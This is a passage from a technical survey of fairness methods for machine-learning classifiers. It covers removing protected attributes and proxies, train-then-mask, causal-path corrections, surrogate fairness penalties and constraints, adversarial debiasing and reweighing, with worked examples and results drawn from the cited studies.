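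Höltgen and Oliver then ran both methods with all the features on three data sets. Two, on income and employment, came from the US census and covered between 1.4 and 3.2 million people each. The third covered 69,372 Swiss job seekers. The protected attributes were sex and race in the American data, and gender and citizenship in the Swiss data. Removing the attribute never lowered accuracy by 1% or more, and sometimes raised it. It also reduced the acceptance gap by between 15% and 80%. The reduction was about 20% for race and largest for sex, with logistic regression on the income data and boosted trees on the employment data.

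On the income data, logistic regression gave being female a weight of −0.86. Setting that weight to zero without retraining would lift women with scores between 0.30 and 0.50 over the threshold. These women made up 6.9% of the people in the data, or about 14% of the women, so the gap between men and women would shrink by about 14 points. The choice of method affected accuracy more than including sex did. Boosted trees reached 82.1% accuracy and logistic regression 77.4%.

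Kamiran and Calders, by contrast, found that removing sex made almost no difference on older census income data. They used a different kind of model, and their data included a family relationship column that revealed many people's sex.

### Sorting job seekers in Austria

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a model that sorts job seekers into three groups by their risk of long-term unemployment. Only the medium-risk group gets access to costly training, on the assumption that its members benefit most. The published version of the model gives women a weight of −0.14 and applies a further penalty for caring duties, but only to women. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the high-risk group, which gets no training. Defenders said that the model follows "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". Höltgen and Oliver report that legal and political controversy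 had kept it out of use as of 2025.

Höltgen and Oliver could not get the Austrian data, so they built an approximation from the Swiss data. They predicted whether each person would be employed for at least six of the next 24 months and classed anyone with less than a 25% chance as high-risk. The AUC here measures how well the predictions separate people who found work from people who did not.

| Model | Men classed as high-risk | Women classed as high-risk | AUC |
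|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

With boosted trees, removing gender would give more women and slightly fewer men access to training, and would barely reduce ranking quality. Whether this is an improvement depends on who benefits from training, which none of these models predicts. Höltgen and Oliver doubt that people at medium risk benefit most.

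### The case for keeping the attribute

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that blinding an algorithm to race is misguided and may do harm. Suppose a college wants its students to succeed and also wants to admit 200 people from a disadvantaged group. It should admit the 200 members of that group with the best prospects, using any information that helps to identify them, which may include race. If coaching inflates test scores more in one group than in another, the same score indicates different prospects in each group, but a model without race as an input has to interpret it the same way for both. On this view, a preference for equity should change how many people the college admits from each group, but not how it predicts anyone's success. In an empirical example on college admissions, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues found that including variables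 such as race can increase both equity and efficiency.

In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), the same four researchers derived the corresponding rule. Under this rule, the college admits everyone whose predicted outcome, given their group and all their other features, exceeds a threshold that may differ between groups.

Removal can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose that three quarters of defendants with a certain criminal record are men, and that 40% of these men and 20% of the women reoffend. A score that ignores sex gives all of them a risk of 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 35%. If a court detains anyone whose risk is above 30%, it will detain the women too, although their actual risk is only 20%. Höltgen and Oliver acknowledge the more general objection that removal may make predictions less accurate for every group,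 and attribute it to Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2023).

In this example, removing sex reduces the gap in detention rates from 100 points to zero, but only because the court now detains women as well as men. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence for removing an attribute unless one also knows who gained and who lost.

Höltgen and Oliver also assume one threshold for everyone, while Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues let it vary by group. If the labels are sound and thresholds can vary, an ideal aware model can match the unaware model's acceptance rate in each group and choose at least as well within that group. With a single threshold, the aware model may have a much larger gap between groups than the unaware model while making only a few more correct decisions.

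The labels matter at least as much. If women really do reoffend less often than men with the same record, ignoring sex is a mistake at their expense. But if a bank approved fewer members of group B because its staff were prejudiced, including group membership helps the model reproduce that prejudice. Höltgen and Oliver object to treating a model's output as a person's "true" probability, since it also depends on the developer's choice of features and method. They suggest training models with and without the protected attribute where possible and clearly justifying any use of it, but they do not recommend removal as a default.

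### Deleting correlated features

If removing the attribute leaves a gap, a developer can also delete the features most closely correlated with it. Kamiran and Calders found that this typically lowers accuracy as well as the gap, and it is hard to know how many features to delete. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) warns that a ban on everything that predicts the attribute would rule out most machine-learned models.

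Correlation is also a poor guide to which features are objectionable. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant, which is correlated with race. Someone predicting sickle-cell anaemia would use the test because the variant causes the disease, and it would be odd to call that racial discrimination. Correlations depend on the population too. A feature might have no correlation with race across the world, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta, so a developer who sells a hiring tool in all these places has no single correlation to test.

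### Training with the attribute and then averaging it out

A bank could instead keep the group column for training and cancel its effect when scoring applicants. The model scores each applicant twice, once as a member of A and once as a member of B, and the bank uses the average. In the postcode example, the two scores are 0.6 and 0.3 in either postcode, so everyone gets 0.45 and no threshold can produce a gap between the groups. The postcode has no effect because it was predictive only as an indicator of group, which the model now has as an input.

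In a linear regression, this means replacing βx + γa with βx + γā, where ā is the average of a in the population. The last term is then the same for everyone, and the permitted feature x keeps its weight β, without omitted-variable bias.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method of this kind. They say it eliminates proxy effects without the loss of accuracy that comes from restricting contentious variables such as zip codes and credit scores outright. Zhu (2024), in *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, describes a general version, in which the score is a weighted average of the predictions for each possible identity. Zhu notes that this version is stricter than requiring equal treatment of people with the same permitted features, because a clever decision maker could satisfy that rule and still discriminate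 through proxies.

Averaging closes the gap in the postcode example only because the postcode has no effect of its own. Suppose instead that the label records repayment, and that people in postcode 1 repay more often in both groups, perhaps because local jobs are more secure. In group A, 80% repay in postcode 1 and 60% in postcode 2. In group B, 30% repay in postcode 1 and 10% in postcode 2. The group sizes, the share of each group in each postcode and the threshold are the same as before.

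| Method | Gap in average score (points) | Gap in approvals (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use group and postcode | 62 | 100 | 81% |
| Delete group | 30 | 60 | 75% |
| Train with group, then average it out | 12 | 60 | 75% |
| Delete group and postcode | 0 | 0 | 55% |

Averaging gives a score of 0.55 in postcode 1 and 0.35 in postcode 2. The remaining 12-point gap in average scores between A and B comes from the postcode's own effect on repayment, and the threshold turns it into a 60-point gap in approvals. Deleting the postcode as well removes both gaps, but the bank then refuses everyone and is right only 55% of the time. Averaging also leaves the scores uncalibrated. Among people who score 0.55, those in A repay 80% of the time and those in B repay 30% of the time.

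The method assumes that whatever predicts the label within a group is a fair basis for decisions. If the labels recorded past approvals, and loan officers had turned down residents of postcode 2 regardless of their group, the averaged model would turn them down too.

The "train-then-mask" algorithm proposed by Ghili and colleagues is closely related. It trains on every feature, then sets the protected attribute to the same value for everyone, for example by scoring all applicants as women. It then adds a constant to all the scores, chosen to maximise accuracy on data held back from training. Ghili and colleagues prove that the result is the most accurate classifier that treats people with the same permitted features alike and preserves the full model's ranking within each group.

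The proof requires that the order in which a model ranks two members of the same group not depend on which group it is. Logistic regression without interactions between features meets this condition, and with such a model, masking and averaging rank applicants identically. A model does not meet it if, for example, a career break lowers men's scores and raises women's. Scoring everyone as a woman would then make a career break raise men's scores too.

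Ghili and colleagues tested the method on three data sets with a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes using a weighted sum of the features. Each cell shows the gap in positive predictions, in percentage points, followed by accuracy.

| Method | Census income (sex) | German credit (age) | COMPAS data (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all features | 17.0; 82.5% | 26; 75% | 35; 76.8% |
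| Delete the attribute | 16.3; 82.4% | 23; 73% | 22; 76.5% |
| Train-then-mask | 9.2; 82.3% | 19; 74% | 20; 76.6% |
| Massage the labels | 5.3; 80.7% | 20; 73% | 23; 74.7% |

Train-then-mask had a smaller gap than deletion in all three cases, at similar accuracy, but the gap was still substantial. On the census data, massaging reduced the gap further but lost more accuracy. The small differences in accuracy there matter more than they seem to, because a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is already right 75.6% of the time. With a neural network, which does not meet the condition on rankings, train-then-mask still ordered 5.8% of within-group pairs in the census data differently from the full model, compared with 8.3% for deletion.

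Train-then-mask does not aim at equal acceptance rates, and Ghili and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They imagine a college that admits three of four applicants from a protected group and two of four from another group. The protected group has better test scores, but the college discriminates against it by rejecting one of its members and accepting an applicant from the other group with identical qualifications. Correcting this discrimination would widen the gap in the protected group's favour, so a method that equalises admission rates would make things worse for that group.

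### Removing proxy use from inside a model

Datta and colleagues say that a model has proxy use if one of its intermediate calculations is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the result. Looking for such calculations can catch discrimination that acceptance rates don't show. In one of their examples, a bank approves people from mostly white zip codes who are keen to borrow and people from mostly black zip codes who are not. If half of each group is keen, the acceptance rates are equal, but the offers in black neighbourhoods go to people who are unlikely to take them.

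To measure the association between an intermediate result X and the protected attribute Z, they use

1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 1 if each variable determines the other and 0 if they are independent. The association has to run in both directions. As Tschantz explains with a sex-segregated gym, the number of someone's locker reveals their sex, but their sex does not reveal the number. The locker room is a proxy by this definition and the individual locker is not. To measure influence, Datta and colleagues replace the intermediate result for one person with that of another person chosen at random and calculate how often the decision changes.

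In the unaware version of the postcode example, postcode has an association of 0.16 with group and an influence of 0.5. Both figures are the same in the example where postcode also affects repayment, because the bank still approves postcode 1 and refuses postcode 2. The measures therefore cannot distinguish a postcode that only stands in for group from one that predicts repayment in its own right. The algorithm by Datta and colleagues lists every calculation that exceeds chosen limits on association and influence, and a human expert decides which uses are acceptable. If a use is unacceptable, the algorithm replaces part of the model with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy least.

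They tried this on a decision tree that predicted income from census data without a gender column. The tree first split on relationship status, which again served as a proxy for gender. The repair kept that split but replaced a later one, on education, with a constant. This made the relationship split much less influential and weakened the association between the tree's predictions and gender.

The method requires access to the model's code, and its result depends on how that code is written. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four properties that they consider natural, so they accept the dependence on code. Their search can also miss many weak proxies that are influential only in combination. Tschantz raises the opposite problem. If a model uses the locker room to predict which exit a gym member will take, the definition flags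 it as proxy use of sex, even though the locker room predicts the exit because of its location.

### Tracing causal paths

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) define proxy discrimination using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Under their definition, a model is free of proxy discrimination if changing the proxy's value, along with everything that change would affect, would leave the distribution of predictions the same.

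Deleting a proxy is enough if it does not affect any of the other features, but can fail if it does. Suppose employers call back fewer applicants whose names are common in a minority group, and that having such a name reduces a person's work experience by one year on average. A hiring model that never receives the name will still penalise these applicants for the lost experience. For linear relationships, Kilbertus and colleagues replace the feature X with X − bP, where P is the proxy and b is its causal effect on X. Here P is 1 for people with such a name and b is −1, so the correction adds a year to their experience. The model needs the name as an input to make this correction.

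The hard part is estimating b. Members of the minority may also have less experience for reasons unrelated to their names, such as having immigrated recently. Comparing the average experience of people with and without such names would mix these causes.

Kilbertus and colleagues also consider a stricter approach, which treats every causal path from the protected attribute to the decision as suspect unless it passes through a variable accepted as a legitimate explanation. The classic example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, their rate was slightly higher than men's. But choice of department may itself result from discrimination, as may job type in the example of the ten job applicants.

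Data alone is not always enough to decide such cases. Kilbertus and colleagues take two causal graphs from Hardt and colleagues and show that both can produce the same data and the same optimal predictor, which discriminates in one graph but not in the other. Any measure calculated from the data, including all the parity gaps, would be the same in both. Their method therefore depends on getting the graph right, and they report no experiments testing it with a slightly wrong graph.

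Their definition also excludes some things that most people would call proxies, because it requires the protected attribute to cause the proxy. Tschantz mentions an employer that wants to avoid workers with high medical costs and so asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both this willingness and low medical costs, but the low costs do not cause the willingness.

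## How is a fairness measure added to the loss?

Deleting features, averaging out the protected attribute and tracing causal paths all change the information behind a decision. Researchers can also leave the information alone and change what training minimises. In the simplest version, the objective becomes

L(θ) + λ × |gap(θ)|,

where θ stands for the classifier's weights, L is the ordinary loss, gap is the parity gap and λ is a number that the developer chooses. The second term is the penalty, and λ works like an exchange rate. If L were simply the error rate, then at λ = 0.5 one extra percentage point of errors would be worth accepting to close more than 2 points of the gap. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears. If λ is very large, the best classifier may be one that refuses everyone, since that closes the gap completely.

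### Why the gap needs a surrogate

The parity gap, like a count of errors, usually stays the same when training changes a weight slightly. It jumps only when somebody's score crosses the threshold, so a plot of the gap against any weight is a series of flat steps.

Training algorithms usually follow the gradient, the slope of the objective with respect to each weight. On a flat step, the penalty's slope is zero, so training proceeds as if λ were zero. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem for the ratio of acceptance rates.

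The usual remedy is a surrogate, a smooth function that replaces the rate. Let t be a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from refusing to accepting. It is positive if the classifier accepts the person, negative if it refuses, and larger in size further from the boundary. In logistic regression, t is the weighted total that the formula 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts into a score. Choose a function φ and define

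surrogate gap = average of φ(t) in A − average of φ(t) in B.

If φ is 1 for positive t and 0 for negative t, this is the exact gap in acceptance rates. A smoother φ has a useful gradient but gives a different value, and much of the research concerns how far that value can be from the true gap. Averaging only over people with positive labels gives a surrogate for equal opportunity instead of demographic parity.

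### Penalising mutual information

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, set out a penalty they first proposed in 2012, the "prejudice remover". It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

Σ P(y, g) × ln [P(y, g) / (P(y) P(g))],

where the sum runs over both outcomes y and both groups g. Mutual information is zero if the outcome is independent of the group and positive otherwise.

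Kamishima and colleagues calculate these probabilities from scores instead of decisions to keep the penalty smooth. A person with a score of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of an acceptance and 0.4 of a refusal. In the postcode example, the unaware classifier's average scores are 0.504 in A and 0.396 in B, so the overall average is 0.45. The mutual information is about 0.006. When the groups are the same size and the gap between their average scores is small, the mutual information is roughly gap²/(8p(1 − p)), where p is the overall average. Halving the gap therefore cuts the penalty to about a quarter.

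The full objective is the sum of the logistic loss, this penalty multiplied by its weight, and a standard penalty on large regression weights that discourages overfitting. Kamishima and colleagues fit a separate set of logistic regression weights for each group, so the classifier is aware, meaning that it uses group membership to make predictions.

The penalty limits the dependence between group and score, but the bank decides by applying a threshold to the score. With a threshold of 0.5, the same postcode classifier approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The mutual information between group and decision is 0.19, more than thirty times the value that the penalty uses.

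In 2017 Kamishima and colleagues identified this mismatch as a major weakness of their own method. They describe a model with one yes-or-no feature in which the label is independent of the group, so the penalty is zero. If 40% of each group have a positive label, their figures imply that people with the feature have a 62.5% chance of a positive label in one group and a 47% chance in the other. A threshold of one half then accepts everyone with the feature in the first group, who make up 32% of that group, and nobody in the second.

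Calculating the penalty from the decisions themselves greatly reduced the remaining dependence on group. But it also brought back the flat steps, so training had to use a search method that does not need gradients.

### Bounding a covariance

Zafar and colleagues use an even simpler surrogate, the signed distance itself. As in the earlier formulas, let a be 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else, and let ā be its average. They train the classifier by solving

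minimise L(θ) subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − ā) tᵢ ≤ c,

where N is the number of people and c is a limit that the developer chooses. The middle expression is the covariance between group membership and signed distance.

If the groups are equal in size, aᵢ − ā is ½ for everyone in A and −½ for everyone in B, so the covariance is a quarter of the difference between the groups' average distances. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) shows that, in general, the covariance is this difference multiplied by both groups' shares of the data. The method therefore corresponds to φ(t) = t. It requires the two groups' average distances from the boundary to be about equal, with distances on the refusal side counted as negative.

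This choice makes the optimisation easy. In a linear classifier, t is a weighted sum of the features, so the covariance is a weighted sum of the entries of θ. The logistic loss is convex, and limiting the covariance keeps the problem convex, so an algorithm can reliably find the best solution without getting stuck at one that is only locally best. The protected attribute appears in the constraint but need not be among the features, so the trained classifier can be unaware of it.

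Zafar and colleagues also reverse the problem, minimising the covariance while allowing the loss to rise by at most a chosen percentage. They intended this version for employers who must meet a performance target but want the smallest disparity it allows. A further variant limits the loss for particular people, so that nobody in a chosen group is refused if the ordinary classifier would accept them.

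The developer sets the covariance limit c, which controls the gap in acceptance rates only indirectly. Zafar and colleagues found in experiments that lowering c brought the rates closer together, but they had no formula relating c to the gap. In a linear classifier, halving every weight halves the covariance without changing any decision, so a limit of 0.1, for example, doesn't correspond to a fixed gap in percentage points.

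Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, extend the method to error rates. With labels y of 1 and −1, the product yt is positive if the decision is correct and negative if it is wrong. They replace t in the covariance with

min(0, yt),

which is zero for every correct decision and more negative for worse mistakes. Counting only people with negative labels gives a surrogate for the false positive rate, and counting only those with positive labels gives one for the false negative rate. Using both constraints aims at equalized odds. The constraints are no longer convex, but each is a difference of two convex functions, and there are fast heuristics for such problems. The heuristics do not guarantee the best solution.

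Zafar and colleagues tested this on 5,278 black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. Ordinary logistic regression was right 66.8% of the time. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it wrongly predicted that 35% of black defendants and 17% of white ones would. Among those who did reoffend, it missed 31% of black defendants and 61% of white ones. With both constraints, the gap in false positive rates fell from 18 points to 3 and the gap in false negative rates from 30 points to 11, while accuracy fell to 66.1%. They think gaps remained because 2,639 training examples were too few to estimate the covariance reliably.

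Reducing the gap between groups in one error rate can widen the gap in the other. In one artificial data set, the unconstrained classifier had gaps of 25 points in false positive rates and 14 points in false negative rates, both to the disadvantage of the same group. Constraining only false negatives reduced that gap to 4 points but raised the false positive gap to 55. Constraining both nearly closed the two gaps, but accuracy fell from 80% to 69%.

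### Training against an adversary

*Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) calls penalties and constraints "explicit" methods because they add a fairness measure to the objective, and it calls adversarial training "implicit". Adversarial training uses a second model, the adversary, which is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's output. In the postcode example, an adversary that saw only the unaware classifier's decisions could predict the group correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

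In the version from *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), the data given to the adversary determines the fairness measure. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the classifier's score. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label, so the score helps it predict the group only if the score contains information about the group that the label does not. For equal opportunity, it trains only on people with positive labels.

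The two models train together. At each step the adversary adjusts its own weights to predict the group better. The classifier adjusts its weights to predict the label better and to make the adversary's predictions worse. Let g be the gradient of the classifier's loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the classifier's weights. The classifier's weights then move in the direction opposite to

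g − proj(g) − αh,

where proj(g) is the part of g that lies along h, and α plays the role of λ.

To see what the middle term does, suppose a classifier has two weights, with g = (2, 1) and h = (1, 0). Lowering either weight would improve the classifier's predictions, but lowering the first would also help the adversary. With α = 0.25 and no middle term, the expression is (1.75, 1), so training lowers both weights and helps the adversary despite the penalty. The middle term subtracts the part of g along h, which is (2, 0). The expression becomes (−0.25, 1), so training raises the first weight slightly and lowers the second. If the step is small, this improves both the classifier's predictions and its resistance to the adversary.

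Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with artificial data. Each person has a group r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u, which is higher by 1 on average in group 1. Ordinary logistic regression produced a weighted total of 0.7u + 0.7r. With the adversary, the total became 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The new classifier in effect subtracts the difference between the groups' averages from u for people in group 1, and the resulting quantity, u − r, has the same distribution in both groups. Deleting r would not have achieved this, because u is a proxy for the group. On census income data, Zhang and colleagues report equalized odds to within 1%.

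In theory, this method can give a stronger guarantee than a penalty on average scores. An adversary's lowest possible loss is the uncertainty about the group that remains given the score. The original uncertainty minus this remainder is the mutual information between score and group. If it is zero, the score contains no information about the group, and acceptance rates are equal at every threshold. An ideal adversary therefore detects differences anywhere in the distribution of scores, whereas Kamishima and colleagues' penalty depends only on each group's average.

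The proof assumes that the adversary finds the best possible prediction and that both models converge, which Zhang and colleagues say is hard to guarantee in theory or in practice. It also requires conditions on the shape of the adversary's loss that, they acknowledge, neural networks rarely satisfy. A weak adversary may fail to predict the group because it cannot represent the pattern that reveals it. For example, defeating an adversary that can fit only straight lines rules out only a linear relationship between score and group.

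### When the surrogate and the gap disagree

A covariance of zero does not guarantee equal acceptance rates. For example, if four applicants in group A have signed distances of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in group B have −1, −1, −1 and 3, the average is zero in both groups. The covariance is therefore zero, which satisfies the strictest possible limit, but the classifier accepts three of the four applicants in A and one of the four in B.

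The table shows the gap under several choices of φ.

| Function φ(t) | Average in A | Average in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| t (the covariance method) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| max(t, 0) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1/(1 + e^(−t)) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 1/(1 + e^(−10t)) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 if accepted, 0 if refused | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The first two functions have no upper limit, so one person far from the boundary can offset three people close to it. An adversary that fits a straight line to the signed distances would also find no relationship between distance and group. But an adversary that guessed group A for every accepted applicant would be right six times out of eight.

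A second problem is that moving the boundary can change the gap without changing the covariance. Adding 2 to everyone's distance leaves the covariance at zero, but the classifier now accepts three of four in A and all four in B, which reverses the gap. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that a classifier's intercept, the constant it adds to every total, never affects the covariance, although it can change the gap a great deal.

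Lohaus and colleagues also checked whether such failures occur with real data. The table compares ordinary training with training under Zafar and colleagues' constraint, which was set to require zero covariance. The surrogate is the difference between the groups' average signed distances. It need not be exactly zero for the constrained classifiers because it was measured on people not used for training. The flexible classifiers can have curved boundaries.

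| Data and classifier | Surrogate | Gap (points) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photos, linear | 0.51 → 0.02 | 25 → 21 | 16% → 16% |
| Census income, linear | 0.86 → 0.00 | 25 → 0 | 19% → 24% |
| Census income, flexible | 0.52 → 0.02 | 21 → 20 | 18% → 18% |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.59 → 0.03 | 17 → 3 | 19% → 23% |
| Dutch census, flexible | 0.50 → 0.07 | 16 → 13 | 19% → 20% |

In the first row, the task was to predict whether a celebrity was smiling from 38 descriptions of a photograph, with sex as the protected attribute. The constraint almost eliminated the surrogate, but four fifths of the gap remained. The linear classifier for census income closed the gap only by predicting the same label for almost everyone, which is wrong 24% of the time. The method can work, as it did on the Dutch data, though accuracy there fell by 4 points.

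Lohaus and colleagues attribute the poor results of flexible classifiers to a mechanism much like the one in the eight-person example. A flexible classifier can change the distances of a few selected people without affecting the rest. This improves the covariance considerably and reduces accuracy only slightly, but it changes few decisions. Simple classifiers have less freedom to do this, although simplicity was not enough on the photograph data.

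### Closer approximations to the step

Khatti and colleagues respond by using surrogates that stay between 0 and 1 and rise steeply near the boundary. One is the steep curve in the eight-person table. They often got better results with another, which starts from a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from −½ to ½:

φ(t) = min(max(t + ½, 0), 1).

The ramp has sharp corners, which cause problems for gradient methods. Khatti and colleagues smooth them by replacing max(t, 0) with ½(t + √(t² + μ)), where μ is a small positive number. A smaller μ brings the curve closer to the ramp. Multiplying t by a number greater than 1 makes the ramp steeper and so closer to the step.

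With such functions, a small surrogate gap can guarantee a small real one. Suppose every person's φ(t) is within γ of 1 if they are accepted and within γ of 0 if they are rejected. Each group's average φ(t) is then within γ of its acceptance rate, so if the surrogate gap is at most ε, the real gap is at most ε + 2γ. Khatti and colleagues state a tighter bound, ε + γ, but it fails in the eight-person example. With the plain curve 1/(1 + e^(−t)), ε is 0.12 and γ is 0.27, so their bound would limit the real gap to 39 points, but the gap is 50. With the steep curve, γ is below 0.0001 and the two bounds are nearly equal. The covariance offers no such guarantee, because signed distances can be arbitrarily large.

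A steeper curve is also closer to flat away from the decision boundary, as the step is. For someone at a distance of 1, the slope is 0.20 on the plain curve but less than 0.0005 on the steep one, so that person has almost no influence on the gradient. Khatti and colleagues did not find that this made training harder with their algorithm, and steeper curves gave better results. But these surrogates are not convex, so training may settle on a solution that is only locally best. The covariance method avoids this risk for linear classifiers.

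### Choosing λ

The right value of λ depends on the units of the loss and the surrogate, so a value that works for one data set may be useless for another. A developer typically trains the classifier with a range of values, measures the actual gap and the accuracy on people whose data was not used for training, and picks the value that gives the best compromise between the two.

Lohaus and colleagues automate the search for λ. Their penalty has no absolute value signs, so it keeps pushing the gap in the same direction after the gap reaches zero. The classifier favours one group at λ = 0 and usually favours the other at λ = 1. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, the gap changes continuously with λ, so some λ in between must give a gap of exactly zero. Their algorithm, SearchFair, finds it by trying the midpoint of the range, measuring the gap in actual decisions and discarding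 half of the range. It does this ten times.

On the photographs, SearchFair reduced the linear classifier's gap to 2 points, with 19% errors. The surrogate that the covariance method drives to zero was 0.42 for this classifier, not far below its original 0.51. SearchFair also uses a surrogate during training, but that surrogate only has to move the gap in the right direction, because the search measures the actual gap. The guarantee does not cover accuracy, and on the census income data SearchFair also ended up close to a classifier that gives everyone the same label.

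Developers usually have to choose other settings too, such as how flexible the classifier may be. Lohaus and colleagues tested two rules for choosing them. One discards any setting with less than 90% of the best accuracy, then picks the remaining setting with the smallest gap. The other picks the most accurate setting among those with a gap below 5 points. Both rules made the covariance method much fairer on most of the data sets, but neither was enough to fix the linear classifier on the photographs. Lohaus and colleagues add that such rules make it hard to tell whether a smaller gap comes from the constraint or from choosing a simpler model.

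### Small groups and mini-batches

A neural network usually estimates the gradient at each training step from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. This works well for the loss, which is an average over everyone in the batch. The parity gap is harder to estimate because it compares averages for separate groups, and a small group may have very few members in any batch.

If a group makes up 5% of the data, a batch of 64 people will contain about three members of the group on average. If the true acceptance rate is 50%, an estimate from three people has a standard error of 29 percentage points. About 4% of batches will contain no members of the group, so they provide no estimate. Equal opportunity is harder to estimate because it concerns only people with positive labels. If 30% of the group have positive labels, 38% of batches will contain no group members with a positive label.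 Estimating the acceptance rate with a standard error of 5 points requires 100 members, which means using a batch of about 2,000 people or oversampling the group.

Noise in the batch estimates makes a penalty based on the gap's absolute value or square positive on average, even for a classifier that satisfies parity exactly. When the true gap is zero, some estimates are positive and others negative, but taking the absolute value or square removes the sign, so the errors don't cancel over many batches. Training can lower this spurious penalty by giving everyone more similar scores, which reduces accuracy without closing any real gap.

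Using all the data at every step removes the noise between batches, but a small group may still have too few members in the whole data set. When Zafar and colleagues constrained the covariance for several racial groups in census data, the category "Other" made up only 0.8% of people, and its acceptance rate did not fully converge with the other groups' rates.

The same difficulty arises with constraints. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent algorithms for constrained training and found that most assume the constraint is known exactly. Only three could handle an upper limit, such as "a gap of no more than 5 points", on a quantity estimated from samples.

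### Penalty or constraint?

For a convex problem such as Zafar and colleagues' original method, choosing between a penalty and a constraint is largely a matter of convenience, because every limit c corresponds to a penalty weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier, that leads to the same classifier. A developer who cares about a particular limit can set it directly instead of searching for the weight.

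When the problem is not convex, a penalty may be unable to reach some good compromises. Suppose training could produce three classifiers.

| Classifier | Errors | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 20 |
| Second | 22% | 8 |
| Third | 24% | 0 |

Minimising the error rate plus λ times the gap selects the first classifier when λ is below 0.3 and the third when λ is above 0.3. No value of λ selects the second. A constraint that limits the gap to 10 points does select it, because the first classifier exceeds that limit and the third makes more errors than the second.

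Kliachkin and colleagues report two further arguments for constraints from Cotter and colleagues (2019). First, the right weights for several penalties may depend on the data set, so practitioners can more easily specify one limit for each goal. Second, the aim of a constrained classifier is clearer, because it should fit the data as well as possible within stated limits, whereas a sum of penalties balances the goals in a way that is hard to interpret. Kliachkin and colleagues point to Ramirez and colleagues (2025) for a detailed case that constraints are preferable to multiple penalties. Khatti and colleagues add that constraints avoid the computing time needed to tune the weights, and that in their experiments a penalty heavy enough to reduce the gap further could lower accuracy much more than a constraint.

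But a constraint helps only if it limits the right quantity. The classifier that kept a 21-point gap on the celebrity photographs satisfied its constraint almost perfectly. Constrained problems are also harder to solve. Kliachkin and colleagues know of no algorithm with proven guarantees for neural networks in general, where the loss and the constraint are both non-convex, can have sharp corners and must be estimated from samples. Limiting the acceptance rates themselves would avoid the errors of a surrogate, but ordinary gradient methods cannot do this because the rates change in steps and are flat in between.

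## How can parity be enforced as a hard constraint?

Gradient methods cannot limit acceptance rates directly, but a developer can change how much each training example counts without changing the learning algorithm. Most learning algorithms accept a weight for each person and try to minimise the weighted number of errors. The simplest method sets these weights once, before training. Later methods retrain the classifier many times and adjust the weights according to its measured acceptance rates, so they don't need the gradients of those rates.

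### Fixed weights

Kamiran and Calders call the simplest method reweighing. It gives each combination of group g and label y the weight

W(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y).

Each person's weight is the share of people who would have their combination of group and label if the two were independent, divided by the share who actually have it. In the paper's example of ten job applicants, half are women and six got the job. Independence would make accepted women 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants, but they are only 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, accepted men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. For each sex, the accepted applicants then have a total weight of 3 and the rejected ones 2, so the weighted acceptance rate is 60% for both men and women, without any labels being changed. If a learning algorithm cannot use weights, the developer can duplicate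 some examples and drop others in the same proportions.

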